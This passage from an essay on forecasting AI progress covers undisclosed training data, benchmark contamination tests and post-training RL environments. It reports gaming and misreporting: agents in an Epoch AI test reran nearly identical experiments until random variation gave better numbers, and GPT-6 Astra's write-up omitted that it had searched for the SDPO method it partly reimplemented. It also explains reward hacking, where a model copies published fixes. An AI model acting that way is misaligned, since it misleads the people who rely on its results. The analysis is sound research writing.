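The amount of data may explain why this result differs from that of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. Twenty per cent of a trillion tokens is 200 billion, a thousand times as many as in their mathematics set. A developer who adds that much reasoning data could build a lead that ordinary fine-tuning can't remove. So if a lead disappears after the adjustment, differences in task data are a good explanation for it, but hidden data may still be the cause of a lead that survives.

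Some of the data's effect may also appear only after fine-tuning. Akter and colleagues found that adding a small set of high-quality examples to a large, varied one made little difference right after pretraining but improved results by an extra 4% after fine-tuning. Someone who tested only the base model would have been surprised by the fine-tuned model's performance.

### Whether fine-tuning hides real differences

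Models with more compute still scored much higher after heavy fine-tuning, and the fitted equation accounted for 99% of the variance on MMLU. The fine-tuning therefore did not make all the models look alike, as it might have.

A subtler problem is that fine-tuning may suit older models better. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that models become harder to adapt after pretraining on very large numbers of tokens, as many newer models have been. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that fine-tuning at their standard learning rate lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and several other recent models, so they used a rate ten times lower for these. They also tested choosing the best of five rates for each newer model while leaving the older models' rates unchanged. On MMLU, this turned a half-point lead for the older models into a half-point lead for the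 newer ones, so the choice of rate doesn't explain why the gap closed.

The comparison at equal compute may also understate progress. Many newer models are small for the amount of text they were trained on, so they take less compute to run but use training compute inefficiently. Llama 3 8B roughly matches the performance of Llama 2 70B, which took similar compute to train and has almost nine times as many parameters. If newer models do as well as older ones despite this inefficiency, something else about them has probably improved, perhaps the general quality of their data.

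The same research group later tested the method more widely in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026), fine-tuning 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks and comparing the rankings. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Fine-tuning raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of pairs on average, up from 76%.

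This agreement doesn't seem to be an artifact of fine-tuning, because a measurement taken beforehand predicted the new rankings. Base models that were better at predicting fresh text before fine-tuning also tended to do better on the benchmarks afterwards, with a τ of 0.78.

These results also bear on whether AI models have one general ability or many separate ones. A single component accounted for 70% of the variance in the models' ordinary scores and 86% after equal preparation. Some of the models' apparent specialisation may therefore come from what their developers trained them on. In *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, a blog post about the work, Zhang (2026) says that the causes of the smaller components are still an open question and that ordinary scores are the better guide to what a model can do immediately. Most capability forecasts are about ordinary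 scores, so a model that is only better prepared can still surprise forecasters.

The choice of practice material is a more serious weakness. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on 500 MATH problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the training dataset. An evaluator could make a gap look larger or smaller by choosing different examples.

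One proposed method needs only one example with a known answer. The model first practises on that example by reinforcement learning. It then practises on the benchmark's questions without seeing the answers, and training rewards it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. In a check on MATH problems, models did about equally well on questions they had practised on and questions they hadn't. In a test on GSM-8K, the method took about a fifth of the computing time of ordinary fine-tuning. It doesn't suit programming, where agreement between attempts is a poor sign that the code works.

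Wang and Heckel used the method to compare a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with versions that other researchers had trained further to reason. Those versions had reported scores 27 points higher on average, but nearly all of this lead disappeared when the models were given the same preparation. Models trained on the outputs of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 still stayed ahead, so equal preparation does not remove every advantage that comes from data.

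### Models that outsiders cannot prepare

All of these experiments used open-weight models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The newest model in the original study dates from June 2024, before reasoning models appeared. Many of the largest recent surprises involve long tasks or open mathematical problems, which have no obvious set of practice examples. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on one task may help less when a model has to combine many skills.

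Computing time is another limit. Fine-tuning the 56 models took about 10,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, compared with about 400 for testing them.

Zhang and colleagues note that some commercial providers don't easily allow fine-tuning, and they blame the providers. Routinely giving every model the same fine-tuning before a test might reduce the incentive to prepare models in secret. *Leaderboard Incentives* models benchmarks as a game between developers. It calls an outcome stable if no developer could gain by changing only its own strategy, and proves that current benchmarks have no such outcome. With the same fine-tuning for every model, under mild conditions there is exactly one stable outcome, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality.

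Even if providers allowed fine-tuning, an outsider would need to know a closed model's training compute to compare it with others at equal compute. The outsider would also need suitable examples. In the 2024 version of their paper, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues warn that the method may not correct for training on proprietary task data. If a developer has paid experts to write thousands of problems unlike any available publicly, outsiders can't give other models the same practice.

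## Working out what a closed model was trained on

Outsiders can't retrain a closed model or inspect its training data, but they can prompt it and look for signs of what it was trained on. The best-documented example involves chess.

In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model meant for ordinary English text, and users quickly discovered that it could play chess. They gave it the moves of a game so far in PGN, a standard notation ("1. e4 e5 2. Nf3"), and it continued the text with the next move. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) describes Carlini's loss to it. The model played well even in positions that had never appeared online, and it made no illegal moves in several thousand. GPT-4, a generally stronger model, couldn't finish a game against him without making an illegal move.

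*A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (Karvonen, 2024) puts the model's strength at 1800 Elo, the level of a strong amateur. On the Elo scale, a 400-point advantage means an expected score of about 91%.

A possible explanation appeared that December in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI paper on whether weak models can supervise stronger ones. The paper used chess puzzles as one of its tests, and an appendix mentions that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, and only games by players rated 1800 or higher.

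### Whether the chess games explain the surprise

The chess games explain the surprise only if they produced the ability, forecasters could not have known about them, and knowing about them would have improved the forecasts.

Karvonen's experiment is good evidence that training on chess games alone can teach a model to play. He trained a model with 50 million parameters on only the text of chess games. It reached about 1300 Elo within a day on four graphics cards, and another run reached 1500 after a few more days, though nobody had given the model the rules or shown it a board. It wasn't replaying games from memory, since every game in a random sample of 100 had departed from the training data by the tenth turn. An 1800 player should still score about 85% against a 1500 player, but Karvonen's model was also far smaller than any reasonable estimate of the size of OpenAI's.

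Nobody outside OpenAI can run the opposite experiment and remove the games from the training data. The web is full of chess, so OpenAI's model might have learned to play without a special collection of games. But Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, reports that no other developer's model had shown a talent for chess by November 2024, and attributes the difference to OpenAI's chess data.

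The chat format may explain some of the bad play instead. The model that surprised people, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, continues a text, whereas most later models reply in a conversation. Willison summarises experiments by the blogger Dynomight, who concluded that presenting a game as a conversation makes the moves much worse. The chat model GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct when the prompt gave three worked examples and told it to repeat all the earlier moves before choosing the next one.

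So GPT-4o already had much of the ability to play chess, but ordinary chat prompts didn't bring it out. The same could be true of GPT-4, which would explain why it made illegal moves despite having so much chess in its training data. It could also be true of other companies' models. If those models still played badly with Dynomight's prompts, that would strengthen the case that their training data is the reason.

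The disclosure also doesn't cover gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the model that caused the surprise. Burns and colleagues describe GPT-4's pretraining data and state in a footnote that the models they studied share that data, but that GPT-3.5 is not one of those models. OpenAI may well have used the same chess collection for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but that is an inference.

It is easier to show that forecasters could not have known about the chess games than that knowing would have helped, since OpenAI mentioned the games only three months after the surprise. Whether the information would have improved a forecast depends on the model. In an invented example, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct plays at 1800 Elo. A forecaster who imagines only scattered chess pages in the training data predicts 1000, and one who knows about the collection of games predicts 1500. The error falls from 800 points to 300, so the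 undisclosed data explains about 63% of the surprise. But the second forecaster would also have expected GPT-4 to play well, and in ordinary chat it couldn't finish a legal game. Knowing about the collection would have made the GPT-4 forecast worse, so the share explained would have been negative.

"Chess games" may also be too vague a description to forecast from. Tang (2026) trained versions of a 25-million-parameter model on chess positions paired with the best move in each, in *Generalization or Memorization?*. A version trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions chose a correct move in 81.7% of test positions, all from puzzles with a checkmate in one to three moves. A version trained on positions from games that a chess engine had played against weakened copies of itself was correct in 2.2%, and only 28.3% of its moves were legal. The second version was trained on only about 55,000 positions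 and received a twentieth of the training, so the kind of position was not the only difference.

The puzzle-trained model also beat ChessGPT, an open model with three billion parameters that other researchers had fine-tuned on games, puzzles and chess websites. ChessGPT's developers had reported that its accuracy on checkmate puzzles rose from 26.5% to 71.4% when the prompt included a hint about how the position stood. In Tang's test, ChessGPT chose a correct move in 27.9% of the positions, and the same kind of hint raised that only to 30.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Tang concludes that these models' benchmark scores come largely from pattern-matching. The tests don't cover OpenAI's models, but they suggest that a forecaster would need to know what kind of chess a model had seen and what kind of test it would face.

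### New questions and altered questions

Developers rarely let such details slip, so outsiders need tests of their own. One approach is to write a twin of a benchmark, with new questions of the same kind and difficulty, and compare the scores:

gap = accuracy on the old benchmark − accuracy on the twin

Memorised benchmark answers don't help a model solve new problems of the same kind. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI (2024) wrote more than 1,200 new problems to match GSM-8K and called the set GSM1k. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM-8K. Models that gave the text of GSM-8K a higher probability tended to have larger drops, as one would expect if they had memorised part of it. The leading closed models showed little sign of a drop.

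Small gaps are hard to interpret. With 1,200 questions in each set and accuracy near 80%, a gap of up to about 3 points could easily be chance. The twin may also be slightly harder than the original, and then every model will appear to have memorised something. Comparing models helps, because a harder twin should lower the scores of all models of similar ability.

Comparing a model's scores on a benchmark and a matching twin also can't show whether the model trained on similar problems. GPT-4's pretraining data included GSM-8K practice problems, which should help about as much on GSM-8K's twin, GSM1k, as on GSM-8K itself. A model can therefore score equally well on both even when much of its score comes from undisclosed data.

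Altering existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Levy in which language models predicted companies' results from financial statements. The models' accuracy dropped to chance when Levy altered the statements, and Levy suspected they had been relying on memory.

A model can do worse on altered problems for reasons other than having memorised the originals. Carlini tested gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on chess puzzles, then on the same positions reached through legal but absurd sequences of moves. The model did only half as well on the second test. The absurd moves may have led it to imitate weak players, or it may have lost track of where the pieces were.

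An alteration can also be too slight to stop a model from recalling the original. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the transcript of a company's earnings call with the names, numbers, places and dates removed. It still correctly identified the company as the furniture company Ethan Allen and the period as the first quarter of 2018. It also named the company in every masked call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. If someone tested GPT-4o's financial judgement on such transcripts, the model might already know what happened next.

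### Scores before and after the cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date its training data ends. If the model does well on events before that date and badly on events after it, memory is a likely reason for the difference.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o, whose cutoff was October 2023, whether quarterly growth in US gross domestic product (GDP) would exceed 2.5%, as it historically has in about half of quarters. They told the model to ignore anything it knew from after 2010. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% for later quarters, so the instruction had no visible effect. For quarters after its real cutoff, it was right 40% of the time.

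No economist predicts growth with 98% accuracy, so here the scores before the cutoff were suspicious on their own. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that, in general, a model's forecasts of events in its training data can't show how well it would have forecast them without that data. A correct answer could come from skill or memorization, and even a wrong answer doesn't rule out memorization, because the model may be imitating someone who doesn't know the outcome.

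Tests limited to events after the cutoff usually have too few cases. GDP figures come out four times a year. If a test covers ten quarters, 40% accuracy means four correct answers. Someone tossing a coin would get four or fewer right 38% of the time, and a forecaster who is normally right 60% of the time would do so 17% of the time. Such a result rules out 98% accuracy, but it can't distinguish a mediocre forecaster from a useless one.

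The same comparison works for benchmark questions that carry dates, such as programming contest problems. It assumes that questions from before and after the cutoff are equally hard and that the cutoff is accurate. But contests may get harder, and a developer may add newer material in post-training, in which case a model could do well on recent questions because it was trained on them too.

### A training method that only the newer models knew

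Researchers can also compare models from before and after a task's publication on that same task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by Epoch AI that allows this comparison. AI agents had to invent a new post-training technique and match the gains of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

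Two models had training data that ended too early to include the SDPO paper. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 15% of SDPO's gain after allowing for how much its method slowed training, or 35% on a generous reading. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came up with a technique that didn't improve performance. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced better numbers, and Epoch AI excluded those gains.

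Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished its analysis, and their training data probably included the paper. They did better, though none matched SDPO. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a method based on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Its write-up didn't mention SDPO, but it had searched the provided code for the name "SDPO" while working. Owen and Bye think memory accounts for most of its score.

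This comparison can't isolate the effect of having a paper in the training data, because the newer models differ from the older ones in many other ways. GPT-6 Astra is a stronger model than GPT-5.6 Sol and might have done better even if it hadn't seen the paper. Claude Fable 5.1 knew about SDPO and tried to implement it but gave up after several bad results, so any gain over Fable 5 probably didn't come from SDPO.

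A second task, based on a method that neither model had seen, would help separate the two effects:

effect of knowing = (new model − old model, on the method only the new model has seen) − (new model − old model, on the method neither has seen)

In an invented example, the newer model recovers 40 points more of the gain than the older one on the method only it knows, and 25 points more on the method neither knows. Knowing the paper then accounts for about 15 points. This assumes the two tasks are equally sensitive to general ability, so it would be better to use several tasks of each kind.

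Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, a test that holds the model fixed and changes only the information available to it. Fable 5 still had to carry out the work, and it did not reach SDPO's original score. But putting a paper in the prompt is not equivalent to including it in the training data, which may also contain discussions of the method and other people's code for it.

Another way to avoid the problem is to choose tasks that are unlikely to be in a model's training data. Epoch AI prefers somewhat obscure games for this reason, and has a benchmark based on the board game Earthborne Rangers. However, an outsider still can't confirm that a developer didn't train on the game.

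### Testing whether a text was in the training data

The most direct question is whether a particular text was in the training set. Attempts to answer it are called membership inference. They rely on the fact that training makes the training text more probable to the model. The simplest method measures the model's average loss on a text x of n tokens,

loss(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens)

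and guesses that the model has seen the text if the loss is below some threshold. A nursery rhyme or a standard legal notice has a low loss whether or not it was in the training set, so better methods compare the loss with that of a second model:

score(x) = loss of the second model − loss of the tested model

A high score means that the tested model finds the text unusually easy to predict.

Membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a given text was in a model's training data, work poorly on large language models. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested several on the Pythia models. They could check every guess because EleutherAI had trained those models on the Pile, a public dataset. Most of the time the attacks barely beat random guessing. Large models are trained on most of their text only once or a few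 times, and one document among hundreds of millions changes the parameters very little. Membership is also hard to define, because an article may be absent from the training set while other pages in the set quote most of its sentences.

Duan and colleagues also found that some apparent successes may be misleading, because the tests compare old documents that the model has seen with documents written after its cutoff. A method can score well on such a test by detecting which texts are recent, even if it can't tell whether the model has seen a given one.

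A method that is nearly useless on a single document can still work on a large collection. Suppose a method flags 52% of documents that were in the training set and 48% of those that weren't. In an archive of 10,000 documents, it should flag about 5,200 if the developer used the archive and 4,800 if not, and chance rarely moves these totals by more than 100. But the method's error rates have to be measured on comparable documents that the model definitely hasn't seen, such as unpublished articles from the same archive. All of these methods also need the probability the model assigns to text that a user supplies, which many commercial services don't provide.

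### Getting a model to reproduce a benchmark

Researchers can sometimes get a model to reproduce its training data, which is much stronger evidence than a low loss. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs from public software projects, partly because models could reproduce pieces of it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI checked.

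OpenAI had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each bug. GPT-5 had the bug's description, the tests and the original human-written fix, and it had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal something about the bug that wasn't in the prompt. A separate model graded how much was revealed, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away.

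GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some bugs. GPT-5.2 produced the right fix for a login function, but the prompt had quoted enough of the description for a good programmer to guess half of the fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word, which is much harder to explain by skill. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both a bug and its fix when given only the bug's identification number.

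Contamination can also show up in a model's reasoning. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required a setting called "edit_only", although the task description didn't. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced a setting with that name, and it added the setting.

OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark was that many tasks were faulty. Engineers examined 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Usually the tests rejected correct solutions, for example because they required a specific function name or checked for features that the description left out.

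That comes to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If an uncontaminated model could solve none of them, its highest possible score would be about 84%. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, about 7 points below the median forecast of 88% from AI Digest's respondents. That forecast would then have been higher than any uncontaminated model could reach, so some of the miss may reflect the faulty tests. Contamination can raise a score while faulty tests lower it, so the score alone isn't enough to tell how much either one mattered.

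OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The same interrogation found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. However, OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks are broken too.

### Estimating the mix from unprompted output

All of these tests check for particular material. To estimate the overall composition of the training data, researchers can have a model generate text without a prompt and look at what kinds of text it produces. A pretrained model learns to imitate its training text, so if 20% of that text was code, roughly 20% of the model's unprompted output should be code.

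In a study of 92 open models, *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used text generated by each model to estimate what it was trained on. They gave each model only a start-of-text marker and collected 5,000 to 10,000 samples. They sampled according to the model's probabilities because always taking the most likely word would have produced the same text every time. Another language model then sorted the samples into web pages, code, books, reference works and academic writing. A person checked its sorting on 300 documents and mostly agreed.

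For models whose training data was public, the estimated share of web content correlated with the true share at 0.916, so the estimates accounted for about 84% (0.916 squared) of the variation in that share between models. The estimated percentages could still be wrong, because estimates that were always 10 points too high would correlate just as well. The method did worse on finer features of style, such as sentence length.

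The method is also too coarse to detect the training data behind many surprises. In the grammar experiment by Renduchintala and Bhatia, material that made up 0.01% of the training tokens raised a score by 35 points. If such material appeared in a model's output at the same rate, 10,000 samples would contain about one example, and the classifier would probably label it as a web page. The method could reveal that a developer had doubled the share of code in its training data, but it would probably miss a small collection of chess games.

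Liu and colleagues worked only with base models. Developers of closed models usually offer only the post-trained version, whose output reflects what the developer rewarded as well as the pretraining data. A chat model that rarely writes code unprompted may still have been trained on a lot of it. An outsider would also need the service to accept an empty prompt, and many services add hidden instructions to the prompt.

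### What a positive or negative result proves

Positive results are usually more informative than negative ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of contaminated models and 1% of clean ones recite the answers in a recall test, and that we put the probability of contamination at 50% before testing. If the model recites the answers, that probability rises to 97%. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to 41%, because the test misses most contaminated models. Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe the evidence of memorisation that a test finds as a lower bound, since a different prompt might have brought out more.

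If a model reproduces a long passage word for word, that is nearly conclusive evidence that it was trained on the passage or a copy of it. A higher score on a benchmark than on a matched version, or on questions from before the training cutoff than on later ones, is weaker evidence, because a difference in difficulty could produce the same gap.

Even conclusive evidence that a text was in the training data doesn't show how much it raised the score. OpenAI found that models were more likely to succeed on bugs they had seen, but did not report how many points this added. We can sometimes set a limit on the effect. Suppose a model beats a forecast by 20 points on a 500-task benchmark, and a recall test shows that it has seen the answers to 50 of the tasks. If it would otherwise have failed all 50, they account for 10 of the 20 points. If it would have solved 30 anyway, they account for at most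 4. Either figure could be higher if the model had seen other tasks that the test didn't detect.

A negative result can still rule out specific explanations. If a model does as well on a large, carefully matched set of new questions as on the original benchmark, memorised answers can't account for much of its score. The remaining explanations are task preparation, better general training data and causes unrelated to data. Tests for specific texts require knowing what to look for, so an outsider can check for a public benchmark or a newspaper's archive, but not for problems that a developer commissioned privately and never published.

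## Post-training tasks as the least visible data

Privately commissioned problems are now an important part of AI developers' training data. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and the startups that supply them, and describe RL environments as central to how the leading labs train their models. The trend started with OpenAI's o1, which was trained on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check. Developers also buy worked examples from experts and generate others with existing models. Very little of this material is on the public web, so word counts from C4 or the Pile are a poor guide to which tasks a recent model was trained on.

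### How developers build and grade a task

An RL environment provides the setting, such as a copy of a software project or an imitation of a website, and each task in it adds a prompt and a grader. For a programming task, a developer might copy a project from just before someone fixed a bug. The model reads the files, edits them and runs the code. When it stops, the grader runs tests, some of which failed before the original fix, and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. For office work, suppliers build imitations of programs like Excel, and the grader compares the model's spreadsheet with a reference solution. If no exact check exists, another language model can grade the work against a rubric.

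The training algorithm compares the model's attempts at the same task. In a simplified form of GRPO, a widely used algorithm,

credit for an attempt = its reward − the average reward of all attempts at that task

If 16 of 64 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Each success gets a credit of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more probable. If all 64 attempts fail or all 64 succeed, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

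### Why occurrences are the wrong thing to count

A document about Dante's birthplace provides the same information to every model that trains on it. A task doesn't. A model that succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts will succeed at least once in n attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

In 64 attempts, a model with a 2% success rate has a 73% chance of solving the task at least once, but a model with a 0.1% success rate has only a 6% chance. The weaker model would usually learn nothing from the task. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks on which the model already succeeds 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A developer might discard a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. The equivalent of "frequency" for an RL task therefore depends on the number of attempts and how hard the task is for that model at that point in training.

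What a model learns from a task also depends on what the grader rewards. A model given a bug to fix may search for the published solution, or look at later versions of the project that contain it. If the grader accepts the copied fix, training strengthens the search for shortcuts instead of skill at fixing bugs. Researchers call this reward hacking, and interviewees consistently named preventing it as a top priority. A forecaster who knew only that a developer had 10,000 bug-fixing tasks could overestimate how much the model would learn about fixing bugs.

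Even a complete list of tasks would leave out most of the text involved, because the model writes its own attempts during training. Developers can use environments for reinforcement learning, or they can skip it and train a model to imitate successful attempts they have collected. One founder of an environment startup told Barber and Denain that it would be "pretty hard to answer" how much customers did of each.

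### What developers buy, and from whom

In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and in rare cases $20,000. A billion dollars would buy between 500,000 and 5 million ordinary tasks, or fewer after paying for the environments. A simple imitation of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a good imitation of a complex product such as Slack at about $300,000. These sums are small next to the cost of computing. OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026, and one supplier, Mechanize, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task they train on.

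Suppliers of post-training tasks include specialised startups and older data companies such as Surge, Mercor, Turing and Handshake. Developers also build environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive rights, so many developers have a reason to buy tasks that their competitors can also buy. Two companies whose models improve at the same thing in the same year may therefore have bought tasks from the same supplier.

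The first environments covered mathematics and programming. The interviewees expected most growth in programming and office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, and one thought mathematics "might be shrinking". Yet some of the largest surprises of 2026 were in mathematics, so a forecaster who relied on the market for environments could have done worse than one who ignored it. Mathematics problems need no simulated software and are cheap to produce, so purchases may be a poor guide to how many of them a developer uses.

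### What 1,535 tasks did to one model

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how much training on one set of tasks improved an open-weight model's work in a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. AI agents built 1,535 tasks in 25 professional fields, such as payroll, astronomy and chip design. An agent that had not helped build a task then tried to solve it. If the supplied files already contained the interesting part of the work, the builders revised the task.

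A DeepSeek model attempted every task twice. The researchers removed attempts that a model would learn little from, but kept some failed ones that contained good diagnosis or recovery from errors. They then trained Qwen3.5-27B to imitate the remaining 2,852 attempts, without reinforcement learning. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, rose from 46.8% to 60.7%. Two larger Qwen models gained 13 and 15 points.

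Other researchers had trained the same model on many more examples, with smaller gains on the earlier Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Training set | Number of examples | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 0 | 41.6% |
| RST | 327,200 | 49.4% |
| Terminal-Universe | 32,000 | 52.8% |
| Zou and colleagues | 2,852 | 55.8% |

The fewer examples a training set had, the higher the score it produced. The attempts in the smallest set were also much longer, averaging 53 exchanges between model and computer, compared with 11 for RST. Length may not explain the higher score, because the groups may have differed in other ways, such as which model they imitated.

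The gains extended to office work, where the model's score on AutomationBench rose from 5.5% to 17.2%. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 18.1% for the company's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 17.4% for Claude Fable 5. If the test conditions were comparable, fewer than 3,000 examples brought a fairly small model to about the same score as two of that summer's leading models. A forecaster who knew only the model's size and training compute would not have expected that.

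Zou and colleagues also checked whether their tasks overlapped with the benchmarks. None of the 1,535 task descriptions shared a run of 13 words with any of the 3,251 benchmark questions. At most 0.6% of all the five-word phrases in any pair of descriptions appeared in both. An AI model read the 190 most similar pairs in full and judged none to be copies or paraphrases.

This is good evidence against copied questions, although the check covered only the descriptions, not the recorded attempts. It doesn't rule out task preparation, because the researchers did not count shared tools or similar patterns of work as contamination. They recorded the DeepSeek model's attempts with Terminus2, the same software they used to run Terminal-Bench, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with that software. The model also improved at office work, which suggests that it learned more than that, but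 some of what it learned may have come from imitating DeepSeek's model and not from anything special about the tasks.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

Imitation can teach a model something new because the examples come from another source. In reinforcement learning, the model produces every attempt itself, and researchers disagree about whether this training can create an ability or only make an existing one more reliable.

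Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but their base models solved more problems when both had many attempts.

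In an invented example, a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 80% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, its average score rises from 1% to 40%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model has a 92% chance of solving each one, while the trained model will solve only the first. Training has made the model much more useful but slightly narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

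One objection is that a model given hundreds of attempts can reach a short numerical answer by luck. There is also evidence that longer training creates abilities. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model for an unusually long time on varied tasks, and it learned to solve some problems that the original had failed on every attempt.

The way developers choose tasks suggests how both findings could be true. A model learns nothing from a task while it always fails at it. But one of Barber and Denain's interviewees described mixing such tasks with easier ones, because after some training on the easier tasks, the model begins to succeed on the harder ones. Each step only strengthens something the model could already occasionally do, but after many steps it may solve problems that the base model would practically never have solved, an effect that a short experiment would miss.

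In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with different rewards. Rewarding correct answers raised its score on 500 MATH problems by 29.1 points, rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from them. The same treatment often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo-2 models.

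Shao and colleagues found that the Qwen model often reasons by writing code, and that its answers are more likely to be correct when it does. It wrote code more often after training, even when the rewards were random. The researchers attributed this increase to a bias in the training algorithm, which can strengthen a model's existing behaviors whatever the reward.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues found a second explanation, contamination. They gave the same Qwen model the first 60% of each of those 500 problems. It completed 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, and it completed none from a set published later. They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards improved the model but random ones did not.

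So undisclosed pretraining data can make a post-training method look surprisingly powerful. Researchers who tested the method only on Qwen and the MATH problems could have credited reinforcement learning with a gain that partly came from memorised answers. But the first view doesn't explain everything, since the model did improve on new problems when the rewards were accurate.

The dispute matters for forecasting. If reinforcement learning mainly makes rare successes common, an outsider can estimate what a model will be able to do by giving an open base model hundreds of attempts, without knowing which tasks the developer will use. If long training creates new abilities, this method will underestimate what the model can do, and knowing the training tasks becomes much more important.

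### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 100% in eight months

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose more steeply in 2026 than those on any other major benchmark, even though its designers had tried to make training useless. The benchmark consists of 135 small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, has made 25 of the games public and keeps the other 110 private. It deliberately made the private games harder than the public ones and different from them.

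A level's score depends on how many actions the player needs to complete it:

level score = (actions a good human tester needed / actions the model needed)²

A model that takes ten times as many actions as the human scores 1%, and one that takes twice as many scores 25%. The test stops a model after five times the human's number of actions, so a completed level scores at least about 4% and an unfinished level scores zero. This scoring makes steady improvement look more sudden than it is.

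According to the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), no leading model scored above 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. François Chollet, its designer, later recalled expecting a leading model to saturate it in about a year, depending on how much developers explicitly targeted it. Less than six months after the release, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 99.9%.

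| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Developer's setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The November figures for the standard setup come from two posts by Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The other November figures are the best scores listed in ARC Prize's *Results*.

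### How much of the rise came from the test software

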